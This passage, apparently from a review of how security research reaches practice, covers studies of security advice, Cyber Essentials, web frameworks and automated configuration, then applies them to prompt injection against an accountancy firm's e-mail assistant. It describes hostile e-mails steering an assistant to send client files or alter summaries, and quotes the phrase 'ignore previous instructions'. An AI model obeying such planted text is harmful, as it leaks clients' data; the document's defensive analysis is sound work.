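Participants who said they knew more about attacks on machine learning were more worried about them. Learning about the attacks may increase concern, or worried people may be more likely to learn about them. Organisations reported more protective measures if they had experienced a circumvention, expected one or had used machine learning for longer. The measures were also self-reported, and nobody checked whether they were in place.

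Appel's 2025 literature review, *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, found that awareness of machine-learning security was generally low. It cites a survey by Boenisch and colleagues in which almost two-thirds of practitioners called security important or very important, but 24% had not heard of any of the four attacks listed.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners about who could access their data and models. All six attacks in the study were possible at some companies, but research papers often assumed that attackers could alter more of the training data, or send more queries, than most companies would allow.

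This does not show that papers on prompt injection also exaggerate attackers' access. Many companies keep their training data private, but anyone can send an e-mail to an assistant that reads incoming mail. The 2023 survey also excluded people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT.

None of these surveys and interviews focused on developers who connect a ready-made LLM to a mailbox or customer database. A more recent user study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), also covers machine-learning attacks in general. A survey of such developers would have to ask what outside text the model reads and which actions it can take. Checking the answers against the application's actual settings would make the survey more convincing, because a developer may wrongly believe that an assistant can't send mail.

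### What people did with official advice

In *Am I Just Dumb?*, Van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues (2026) gave 28 people in the Netherlands two pieces of official advice, to change default passwords and to check that devices are up to date. Each person tried to apply both to three of six popular household devices, including a camera, a printer and a smart speaker, for a total of 168 sessions.

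Participants could use manuals, apps and the web, and had about ten minutes per task. They showed how they would make each change but did not complete it, so the devices stayed the same for everyone. The researchers recorded how far each person got and whether they believed they had applied the advice.

The password advice was about simple, publicly known passwords that manufacturers supply with their devices. Before the sessions, the researchers had checked all six devices and found no such password. They told participants that a setting might not apply or might be impossible to find, but no participant concluded that the password advice might not apply to the device. Most instead found the password for their online account with the manufacturer, which controls access to the account rather than the device.

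| Advice | Where the session ended | Sessions | Sessions in which the person believed they had applied the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the default password | No password setting | 33 | 1 |
| Change the default password | Password for the online account | 50 | 49 |
| Change the default password | Password setting on the device | 1 | 1 |
| Check for updates | No update | 27 | 0 |
| Check for updates | Update for the phone app only | 19 | 19 |
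| Check for updates | Status of the device's own software | 38 | 35 |

A survey that asked these people whether they had followed the advice would have counted 105 successes in 168 sessions, but they had reached what the advice described in only 35 of those 105. The single password setting on a device does not count because its code was unique to that printer, not publicly known.

The wording on the screen often mattered. People reached the camera's software status in 11 of 13 sessions. Its app used the same words as the advice and displayed a message that everything was up to date. On the printer, they succeeded in only 3 of 13 sessions. The humidity meter's app also matched the advice, but half of the sessions with it ended without an update.

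The advice never used the word "firmware", the usual name for a device's built-in software, but several apps did. Two participants said they didn't know what it meant, and another was afraid that touching it might break something. On the smart plug, the firmware entry was next to the one for updating the app. Nine people chose the firmware entry and seven chose the app entry.

Participants consulted help pages, manuals or the web in 66 sessions, and half of these searches failed. Nothing in the sources indicated that a feature was missing, so people who found nothing could not tell whether to stop looking. Half of the participants blamed themselves, including the one whose question became the paper's title, but they did about as well as the others.

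This was a small laboratory study, most participants had a university-level education, and five of the six devices had English menus although the sessions were in Dutch. People at home might give up sooner or ask a relative for help. The study still gives good reason to distrust people's reports that they followed advice, because participants who were neither lying nor careless mistook a real setting with a plausible name for the right one.

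The same could happen with LLM advice. Suppose the accountancy firm's owner reads that an assistant's access should be limited and switches off the use of conversations for training. That protects some information, but the assistant can still read every client file. The owner might tell an insurer in good faith that the firm had followed the advice. Asking the assistant to open a harmless file that should be off limits would reveal the mistake.

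Van Harten and colleagues want manufacturers to state which of the features named in common advice a device has. They also recommend wording that shows whether a setting belongs to the device, the app or the account, and designs that make the task unnecessary. In six sessions, the device started updating by itself or showed that updates were automatic, and the participants had no doubts about the result. The vendor of an e-mail assistant could leave sending off by default and say so at the top of the settings page.

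The password advice may itself have needed removing or narrowing. ETSI's standard for consumer devices requires each password to be unique to the device or chosen by the user, and British law now enforces that rule. New devices that comply have no shared password to change, but older devices remain in use, so a writer would have to say which devices the advice is for.

### When advice costs more than it saves

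People may also understand advice and decide against it. In *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Cormac Herley argued that users can be rational to reject security advice, because following it often costs them more than the harm it prevents. The same reasoning applies to a single instruction. If following it takes c hours a year, an attack would cost L hours, and the instruction reduces the yearly chance of an attack by d, it saves time only if

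c < d × L

The update checks in the Dutch study took about five and a half minutes on average. At that rate, someone who checked ten devices four times a year would spend about 3.7 hours a year on checks. If cleaning up after a break-in takes ten hours, the checks save time only if they reduce the yearly chance of a break-in by more than 37 percentage points. With practice, each check might take one minute, which would lower the threshold to about 7 points, but checking a smart plug might not reduce the chance by even that much.

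The calculation so far leaves out harm to other people. An attacker who takes over a camera may use it to attack someone else's website without the camera's owner noticing. It can then be rational for the owner to ignore the advice, even when following it would be better for everyone collectively.

The accountancy firm faces a similar choice over approving outgoing mail. In an invented example, an employee spends ten seconds on each of 60 drafts a day, 220 days a year, which comes to about 37 hours. If dealing with a leaked file would take the firm 200 hours, the approvals save it time only if they reduce the yearly chance of a leak by more than 18 percentage points. If the leak would also take up 1,000 hours of the affected clients' time in total, the approvals save time overall if they reduce that chance by more than about 3 points. A rule that cut the risk by 10 points would therefore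 be worth having overall but would look like a waste of time to the firm.

The firm might accept a less demanding rule. If the assistant asked for approval only before writing to a new address, perhaps five times a day, the checks would take about three hours a year. They would be worth that time if they reduced the risk by 1.5 points. The product would need to support this rule, and the rule would miss an attacker who had taken over a known client's account. But employees would be less likely to tire of approving requests.

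Herley's argument gives writers a reason to estimate how long each item of advice takes to follow. If every item that the experts in the 2020 study called useful took as long as an update check, following all of them once would take about 30 hours. The argument does not show that any particular item is worthless, because in most cases nobody knows d, the amount by which the advice reduces the risk, and a loss that could close the firm matters more than its average cost suggests.

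### Asking a chatbot instead

A reader who finds the official advice too long or vague can ask a chatbot instead. Prakash, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested such answers in *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained*. They collected 900 questions, mostly from help pages published by government agencies, security companies and other organisations, and put them to OpenAI's GPT-4. Five researchers rated the answers using authoritative sources.

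They found 73% of the answers fully accurate and 68% fully thorough. Only 415 of the 900 (46%) were accurate, thorough, relevant and direct. The researchers also gave Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini 172 of the questions that GPT-4 had answered imperfectly, and found the same kinds of error. Because the questions were selected this way, the results can't show which model was best.

Some mistakes came from outdated advice. All three models recommended mixing character types in passwords and changing them regularly, which NIST no longer supports. They also suggested that a padlock symbol in the browser means a website is trustworthy, although criminals' websites can show one too.

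The most common problem, found 169 times, was wrong or incomplete instructions for using a particular program. For example, Gemini directed Safari users to a menu item that no longer existed. GPT-4's answers were fully accurate, thorough and relevant for 44% of questions about specific products or companies, compared with 60% of other questions. This is a serious weakness because short official advice often leaves out the exact steps. A business owner who has read "limit what the agent can access" is likely to ask a chatbot where to find the setting.

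The models in the 2024 study are now old. Chai, Sun and Staddon (2026) tested newer ones on a narrower task in *Semi-Automated Detection of Gaps in LLM Security Knowledge*, a paper for the AISec workshop in November 2026. They gave five models complaints that people had sent to a US consumer agency and asked whether each described an impostor scam, in which a criminal pretends to be a trusted person or organisation. They repeated the test for identity theft with a second set of complaints.

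Each model first labelled the complaints without help, then labelled them again with an official explanation of the topic added to the prompt, one explanation at a time. If an explanation changed many of the answers, Chai and colleagues took this as a sign that it contained information the model had lacked. They measured agreement between the two sets of answers with kappa (at most 1), and a model passed if kappa was at least 0.85 in every comparison.

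The test doesn't require anyone to know the right answers, but to check whether it worked, the researchers labelled 1,357 complaints for impostor scams and 981 for identity theft. The table gives results from the first of two runs. Precision is the share of the complaints a model flagged, without an official explanation, that the researchers had also labelled as that scam or theft.

| Model | Impostor scams: lowest kappa | Impostor scams: precision | Identity theft: lowest kappa | Identity theft: precision |
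|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 0.87 | 82% | 0.74 | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 79% | 0.46 | 72% |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.54 | 52% | 0.65 | 57% |
| GPT 4.1 | 0.74 | 60% | 0.69 | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 71% | 0.51 | 60% |

GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on impostor scams and were also the most precise. No model passed on identity theft. Chai and colleagues conclude that the test works, and its results match the precision figures reasonably well.

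The identity theft results are less reassuring, because GPT 5.5 had the most stable answers by this measure but the lowest precision. When it flagged a complaint as identity theft, it was right only slightly more often than the 44% someone would have scored by giving every complaint that label. A model can give the same wrong answer with and without help, and its consistency would then look like knowledge on this test.

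Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem. It was the most precise model without help, but its precision fell from 72% to about 52% with four of the eight official explanations. The researchers acknowledge that the explanations were meant to help victims and did not clearly separate identity theft from other fraud. The drop may therefore be due as much to the official text as to the model.

Neither study tested questions about the security of LLMs themselves. The 2024 study's questions covered seven areas, including passwords, scams and software updates, and the 2026 study's covered only impostor scams and identity theft. Neither study observed what people did with a chatbot's answers.

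Chai and colleagues say that others could adapt their method to new subjects and sources. For prompt injection, a researcher could ask a model whether an incident report describes an attack, with and without official guidance in the prompt. But public reports of such attacks are scarce and often omit the cause. The choice of guidance would also matter, because a definition that covered only typed input might make a model miss hostile e-mails it would recognise without the guidance.

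## How earlier security fields moved research into practice

Since the early 2000s, web developers and office managers have received security advice as ranked lists, catalogues of weaknesses, requirements for testers, small sets of basic measures, and products with safe settings already switched on. The evidence on how well these worked comes from websites, office networks and Windows computers, so it applies to LLM systems only by analogy.

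### Three documents for web developers

OWASP published its first Top 10 for web applications in 2003, twenty years before its LLM list. A developer can read the ten headings in a few minutes and learn, for example, that attackers may slip commands into a database query. OWASP describes the list as an awareness document, but many firms treat it as a minimum standard. The payment card industry's security standard has cited OWASP's work as a source of good practice, and some buyers ask vendors whether their software complies with the Top 10. A vendor's yes means little, because there is no clear point at which a developer has done enough about a broad category such as "insecure design". The list also leaves out any risk ranked below tenth.

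MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) has more than 900 entries, most of which describe a single kind of software mistake. It gives people and scanning tools shared names for flaws, so a developer with reports from two scanners can see that both found CWE-89, SQL injection. To find the right entry, readers must already know roughly what is wrong, and the catalogue doesn't show which entries matter most for a particular product.

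MITRE's entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, is titled "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". Its entry for SQL injection has a similar title, so readers may look for an equally complete remedy for prompt injection, but none exists.

OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) is a list of requirements that a tester can check. For example, one requirement is that database queries are parameterised or have equivalent protection, and someone with access to the code can check whether this is true. Version 5.0, from 2025, has about 350 requirements in three levels of strictness. This detail makes the ASVS much more precise than the Top 10, but using it involves choosing a level and working through the requirements with a good knowledge of the application. It is unsuitable for the owner of an accountancy firm, who could instead ask a vendor for the results.

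Good evidence on whether these three documents prevent break-ins is hard to find, but some evidence shows who uses them. For *Understanding Hackers' Work*, Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed twelve professionals, mostly in central Europe, who attack clients' systems with permission to find flaws. Their companies' checklists often started from the Top 10, the ASVS and OWASP's testing guide. The companies seldom published what they added, so much of what they learned from paid tests stayed private.

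The testers considered web and mobile applications similar enough to share a checklist, but found connected devices too varied. LLM applications may be more like connected devices, because an e-mail assistant, a coding tool and a programming tutor can use the same model but share few permissions or dangers.

### Five controls for any firm

The Center for Internet Security sorts its recommended measures by what an organisation can manage. Version 8 of its controls has 153 measures. Of these, 56 form Implementation Group 1, which is for small organisations with little security expertise, and two further groups add the rest. A small firm no longer has to choose from the full list, but 56 measures are still a lot for an office of ten people.

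The British government went further with Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme that began in 2014. It covers five areas:

- firewalls, which limit what outsiders can reach
- secure configuration of computers and network devices
- control of user accounts and their access
- protection against malware
- prompt security updates

To get a Cyber Essentials certificate, a firm answers an online questionnaire, a board member signs it, and an assessor reviews the answers. The certificate lasts a year. A stricter version, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent tests of the firm's systems.

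The Cyber Essentials list stayed short because its authors had a specific threat model, an attack from the internet using publicly known tools. The NCSC recalls that outside groups suggested many more controls. The scheme's authors asked whether each one would make a tangible difference against that attack, and took into account that every addition would make the scheme harder and more expensive. The writers of public advice whom Neil and colleagues interviewed had no comparable rule for deciding what to leave out. Because of its narrow focus, Cyber Essentials doesn't cover more advanced, targeted attacks, and the government tells organisations that face them to do more.

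Even this small set has reached few small firms. About 31,000 organisations held a certificate in February 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible, as The Record reported. By May 2025 there were about 35,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Senior Execs Falling Short on Cyber-Attack Preparedness, NCSC Warns* (2025). The scheme's operator calculated the share of private businesses with a certificate in 2023:

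| Size of business | Share certified |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 staff | 0.2% |
| 10 to 49 staff | 3.8% |
| 50 to 249 staff | 12.6% |
| 250 staff or more | 30.8% |

Firms often had an outside reason to take part. In Pye Tait Consulting's government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), 35% of certified organisations said they first joined mainly because government contracts required it.

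Counting certificates understates how many firms use the advice. In a 2023 survey that the UK government cites, 20% of businesses said they followed the controls in all five areas, whether or not they had a certificate. But a certificate for how a firm manages information security, such as ISO 27001, does not guarantee that the firm has the basic controls in place. Of 53 organisations with ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials certification, 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. A buyer should be just as cautious about a vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for managing AI.

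### Does Cyber Essentials prevent break-ins?

Two studies by Such and colleagues examined whether the five controls would block known weaknesses. In the first, from 2015, the controls mitigated 99% of 200 weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet. The second, from 2019, found 137 weaknesses that applied to at least one of 20 small and medium-sized firms. The controls fully mitigated 69% of these and partly mitigated another 29%. These results support the choice of controls, but they don't show how many certified firms keep them working all year.

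Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. It did not try to count successful attacks, because a firm may never have had one or may be unwilling to admit it. Among the current and former holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them better against common threats. But the uncertified organisations rated their own understanding and confidence about as highly. The evaluators suspect that the uncertified organisations are overconfident, which may be right, but certificate holders can misjudge their own security too.

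The two groups were also hard to compare. Certification companies passed the survey link to their own clients, so nobody knows how many clients received it or how typical the respondents were. Six percent of the uncertified organisations contacted for the telephone survey took part. The evaluators weighted the results by size and nation but could not match similar organisations in detail.

The best-known evidence comes from insurance. Certified organisations with a turnover below £20 million can opt in to a policy with £25,000 of cover at no extra cost. The evaluation quotes an NCSC report that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than others with the same policy, based on claims data from 2022. The evaluation doesn't give the number of claims or adjust for other differences between the groups.

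For the scheme's tenth anniversary in 2024, the NCSC published a higher figure. According to the provider of the free insurance, certified organisations were 92% less likely to claim. In a speech, the UK cyber security minister presented this as proof that the scheme works. A 2026 UK government press release says there were 92% fewer claims "last year" and again calls this proof. Because the number is the same two years later, it is unclear whether anyone measured it again.

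Pye Tait Consulting acknowledges that certificate holders may be "more predisposed to being cyber secure". If careful firms are more likely to get certified, this selection bias can produce a large difference between certified firms and others even if the certificate has no effect.

Suppose careful firms make 2 claims per 1,000 firms a year and careless ones make 20, with or without a certificate. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 10% of uncertified firms are, the rates are

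certified: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 per 1,000

uncertified: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.2 per 1,000

Certified firms would then claim 79% less often, although certification had no effect in this invented example.

Selection would have to be strong to explain the whole difference, however. If the certificate has no effect, certified firms claim at least as often as careful firms, and uncertified firms claim no more often than careless ones. Careless firms would have to claim at least 12.5 times as often as careful firms (1/0.08) to produce a difference of 92%, and at least five times as often to produce one of 80%. Gaps that large are possible, but it seems more likely that the controls account for part of the difference.

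Insurance claims are also an imperfect count of attacks. Some certificate holders told the evaluators they already had a larger policy elsewhere, so they might claim on that instead. Others may forget they have the free cover. Uncertified firms that follow all five controls bias the comparison the other way, making the controls look less effective than they are.

A fairer test would be to offer free help with certification to a random half of a group of willing firms, then compare break-ins in the two halves. A cheaper one would be to compare firms that joined because of a government contract with similar firms that had no such contract. This would remove some of the selection bias, because the firms with contracts had less choice about joining.

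The evidence on suppliers is weaker still. The minister said that organisations which require certification from their suppliers "experience fewer third party cyber incidents". In the evaluation published the same day, only 8% of certificate holders had noticed fewer incidents since using the scheme to manage risk from suppliers. Another 35% had not, and 57% found it too difficult to say. The NCSC also promotes a company with a large supply chain that reports around 80% fewer incidents since it began requiring certification from suppliers. One company's experience, without a comparison group, can't show that the requirement caused the drop.

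### Defaults that spare the developer the decision

The strongest sign of progress in Happe and Cito's interviews concerns web frameworks, which give developers ready-made code for common tasks. If a developer uses the framework's usual function to look up a customer, the framework can build a parameterised query, which protects the developer even if they haven't read the Top 10 and don't know what a parameterised query is.

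Several web testers said that injection attacks common ten years earlier had become rare. They attributed this to frameworks with sensible defaults. Five of the twelve interviewees discussed how frameworks affected their work, and three mentioned that developers had become more aware of security. Some testers found web applications so much harder to break into that they considered changing their speciality.

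OWASP's web list fits this account. Injection ranked first in 2017, third in 2021 and fifth in 2025, although OWASP also changed its categories and data between editions. Neither source shows how much of the improvement came from frameworks. Happe and Cito point out that the interviewees might overlook flaws in places where they rarely look. Clients who pay for security tests may also be more careful than most.

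Defaults left one large problem, authorisation, to the people who build each application. The testers spent most of their time checking whether one user could see or change another user's data. A framework can separate a name from a database command in any application, but it can't come with a rule for whether an office assistant should be allowed to open the payroll. The testers had to learn each client's rules, and often had to guess them when the client had no documentation.

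Happe and Cito distinguish practitioners, who test a different client's system every week or so, from security researchers, who may spend years on one kind of attack. Practitioners use the researchers' tools and write-ups. All twelve interviewees said they needed to keep learning, and Twitter was their most common source. Happe and Cito's interpretation, which the interviewees did not report themselves, is that much academic work helps practitioners only indirectly, when it "trickles down" through security researchers.

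One example is fuzzing, in which a program sends huge numbers of unusual inputs to software to make it fail. A search for academic work on fuzzing web applications returned about 23,000 results. But a typical assessment of a client's systems for known weaknesses lasted two to four days, too little time to set up a fuzzer and analyse what it found. Automated prompt injection attacks that need thousands of queries may also take too long. A small vendor is more likely to use them if someone turns them into a tool that runs in an afternoon.

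### When written advice becomes executable

Default settings have to suit most customers, so a manufacturer may leave a convenient feature on that a bank or ministry would switch off. Such customers use configuration guides, which recommend values for hundreds of settings. The guides' publishers often supply a program that checks the settings, but an administrator still has to read the instructions and make many changes by hand.

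*Automated Implementation of Windows-related Security-Configuration Guides* (Stöckle, Grobauer and Pretschner, 2020) describes software that automatically applies the written rules in such guides. The software finds the setting's name and recommended value in each rule, then checks them against files in which Microsoft defines the available settings and their valid values. If the rule passes, the software converts it into a command and runs it. If not, it suggests the closest valid settings and leaves the correction to a person.

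Without help, the software handled 173 of the 274 rules (63%) in a US defence agency's guide to Windows Server 2016. After a person corrected or added 27 others and removed two that it couldn't carry out, the software could apply 200 (73%). The 83% and 96% in the paper's summary cover only the 207 rules for which the publisher supplied an automatic check. Stöckle and colleagues estimate that the whole process, including corrections, took about 20 minutes.

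Stöckle and colleagues then applied 12 guides from the Center for Internet Security to Windows, Office and two browsers. Fresh installations already satisfied 357 of the 2,014 automatically checked rules (17.7%). After the software ran, they satisfied 1,965 (97.6%). The researchers traced the remaining failures to errors in the guides or in Microsoft's files. One rule for Word had a title about disabling a setting but instructions for enabling it. Another had different values in its written instructions and its automatic check. Making the advice executable therefore also exposed mistakes that a person working through hundreds of settings could easily miss.

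The evaluation counted settings, so it doesn't show how many attacks the changes would stop or which programs they might disrupt. Stöckle and colleagues say that organisations almost always need to adapt a public guide before using it. Their method also depends on the guides using nearly identical sentences for every rule and on Microsoft publishing machine-readable definitions of most settings. When the researchers began similar work on Android, they found no such definitions and had to write their own.

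"Limit what the agent can access" is too vague for this process because it does not specify a setting or a value. An instruction such as "Set *send external mail* to *ask first*" would work if vendors of assistants agreed on names for such settings and published the valid values. The owner of the accountancy firm could then download a recommended configuration and use software to report any setting that differed from it.

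### What carries over to language models

Frameworks could spread a complete fix for SQL injection, but for prompt injection their defaults can only limit what happens after an attack succeeds. A vendor may also replace the model behind an assistant before the assistant's yearly certificate expires.

Both problems are less serious for advice about permissions. If ordinary software prevents an assistant from sending mail, the assistant still can't send it after the model is replaced. The table uses invented examples to apply each form of advice to the firm's e-mail assistant.

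| Form | Version for an e-mail assistant | After a change of model | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked list | "Prompt injection can come from incoming mail" | Still true, though its rank may change | What to do about it |
| Catalogue | One entry for instructions hidden in e-mail, another for excessive permissions | The names stay useful | Which weakness matters most to the firm |
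| Verifiable requirement | "No message leaves the firm without approval outside the chat" | Still valid, but worth retesting | False or incomplete summaries |
| Small set of controls | Limit file access, block automatic sending, clear saved memory, keep logs, install updates | Mostly still valid | Attackers outside the chosen threat model |
| Safe default | Sending is off when the firm first connects its mailbox | Still works if the update doesn't reset it | Whether each employee should see each file |

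A requirement that the model itself resist prompt injection would be much harder to verify, and the tester would have to start again after each update.

The small set would probably help non-specialists most, provided that its threat model is as narrow as the one for Cyber Essentials. For the accountancy firm, the attacker could be a stranger who can send e-mail but can't log in. The set would include a control only if it made a clear difference against that attacker at a cost the firm could bear. Blocking automatic sending would qualify, but a filter for the phrase "ignore previous instructions" would not.

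Safe defaults require even less work from the owner, but vendors have reasons not to provide them. An assistant that sends email by itself is more impressive in a demonstration than one that prepares drafts. Cyber Essentials suggests that a buyer as large as a government can put pressure on vendors by making basic controls a condition of its contracts. These contracts could require vendors to deliver assistants with sending switched off, which would also protect small customers who buy the same product.

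### Too few defences or too little translation?

All of these methods need a working defence to pass on. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) argues that academic incentives favour research on attacks. Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In a further set of surveys, the average ratio was 2.15 to 1, and the four surveys on LLMs ranged from 0.81 to 1 to 5.13 to 1.

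The totals depend heavily on which reviews Zhang included. Before duplicates are removed, the 16 reviews cite 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, or 1.40 attack papers for each defence paper. Without one review of attacks on image classifiers and similar models, which cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, the ratio falls to 1.10. Without a review of provable defences, which cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers, it rises to 1.92. Zhang acknowledges that citations in reviews don't measure the field's whole output. The counts show an imbalance in these reviews, but not how large it is across the field.

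Zhang's explanation of the incentives is more convincing than the counts. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, but reviewers expect a defence to work on many models against attackers who adapt, without making the system much less useful. A researcher can also demonstrate an attack in a laboratory, while a defence may require changes to a product that only its manufacturer can make.

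One objection is that an attack-heavy literature is appropriate while researchers are still learning how AI systems fail. Zhang accepts this for newer topics but finds it less plausible where researchers have studied the main attacks for years. The gap between attack and defence papers in the reviews widened as the field grew, though the reviews underrepresent newer work.

A second objection is that the imbalance is real but the proposed remedy is wrong. On this view, researchers have already proposed many defences, and organisations don't use them because they are slow, expensive or hard to fit into existing systems. More papers would not change that, so money and effort should go into engineering, maintenance and help with adoption instead.

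Zhang concedes that this may be correct in some areas and widens the proposal to include deployment work, maintained benchmarks and better ways for companies to share what they learn. But Zhang replies that outsiders can't examine or build on defences that exist only as private engineering practice. The difficulty of translating research into practice is therefore another reason to reward public work on defences. Zhang doesn't say which rewards would encourage that work.

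The history of SQL injection favours the second objection, because developers had parameterised queries for years before frameworks made them routine. CaMeL does too. In tests by Chang and colleagues, an agent using it failed at most of its ordinary tasks, so someone has to make the design more practical before a small firm can benefit. However, most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked failed against a determined attacker, and making those easier to use would only have spread them faster.

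Developers already know how to stop prompt injection from making an assistant send a client's file without approval, so the accountancy firm mainly needs a product that does this by default. But nobody has yet shown a reliable way to stop a hostile e-mail from removing a deadline from a summary, so the firm still depends on new research for that.
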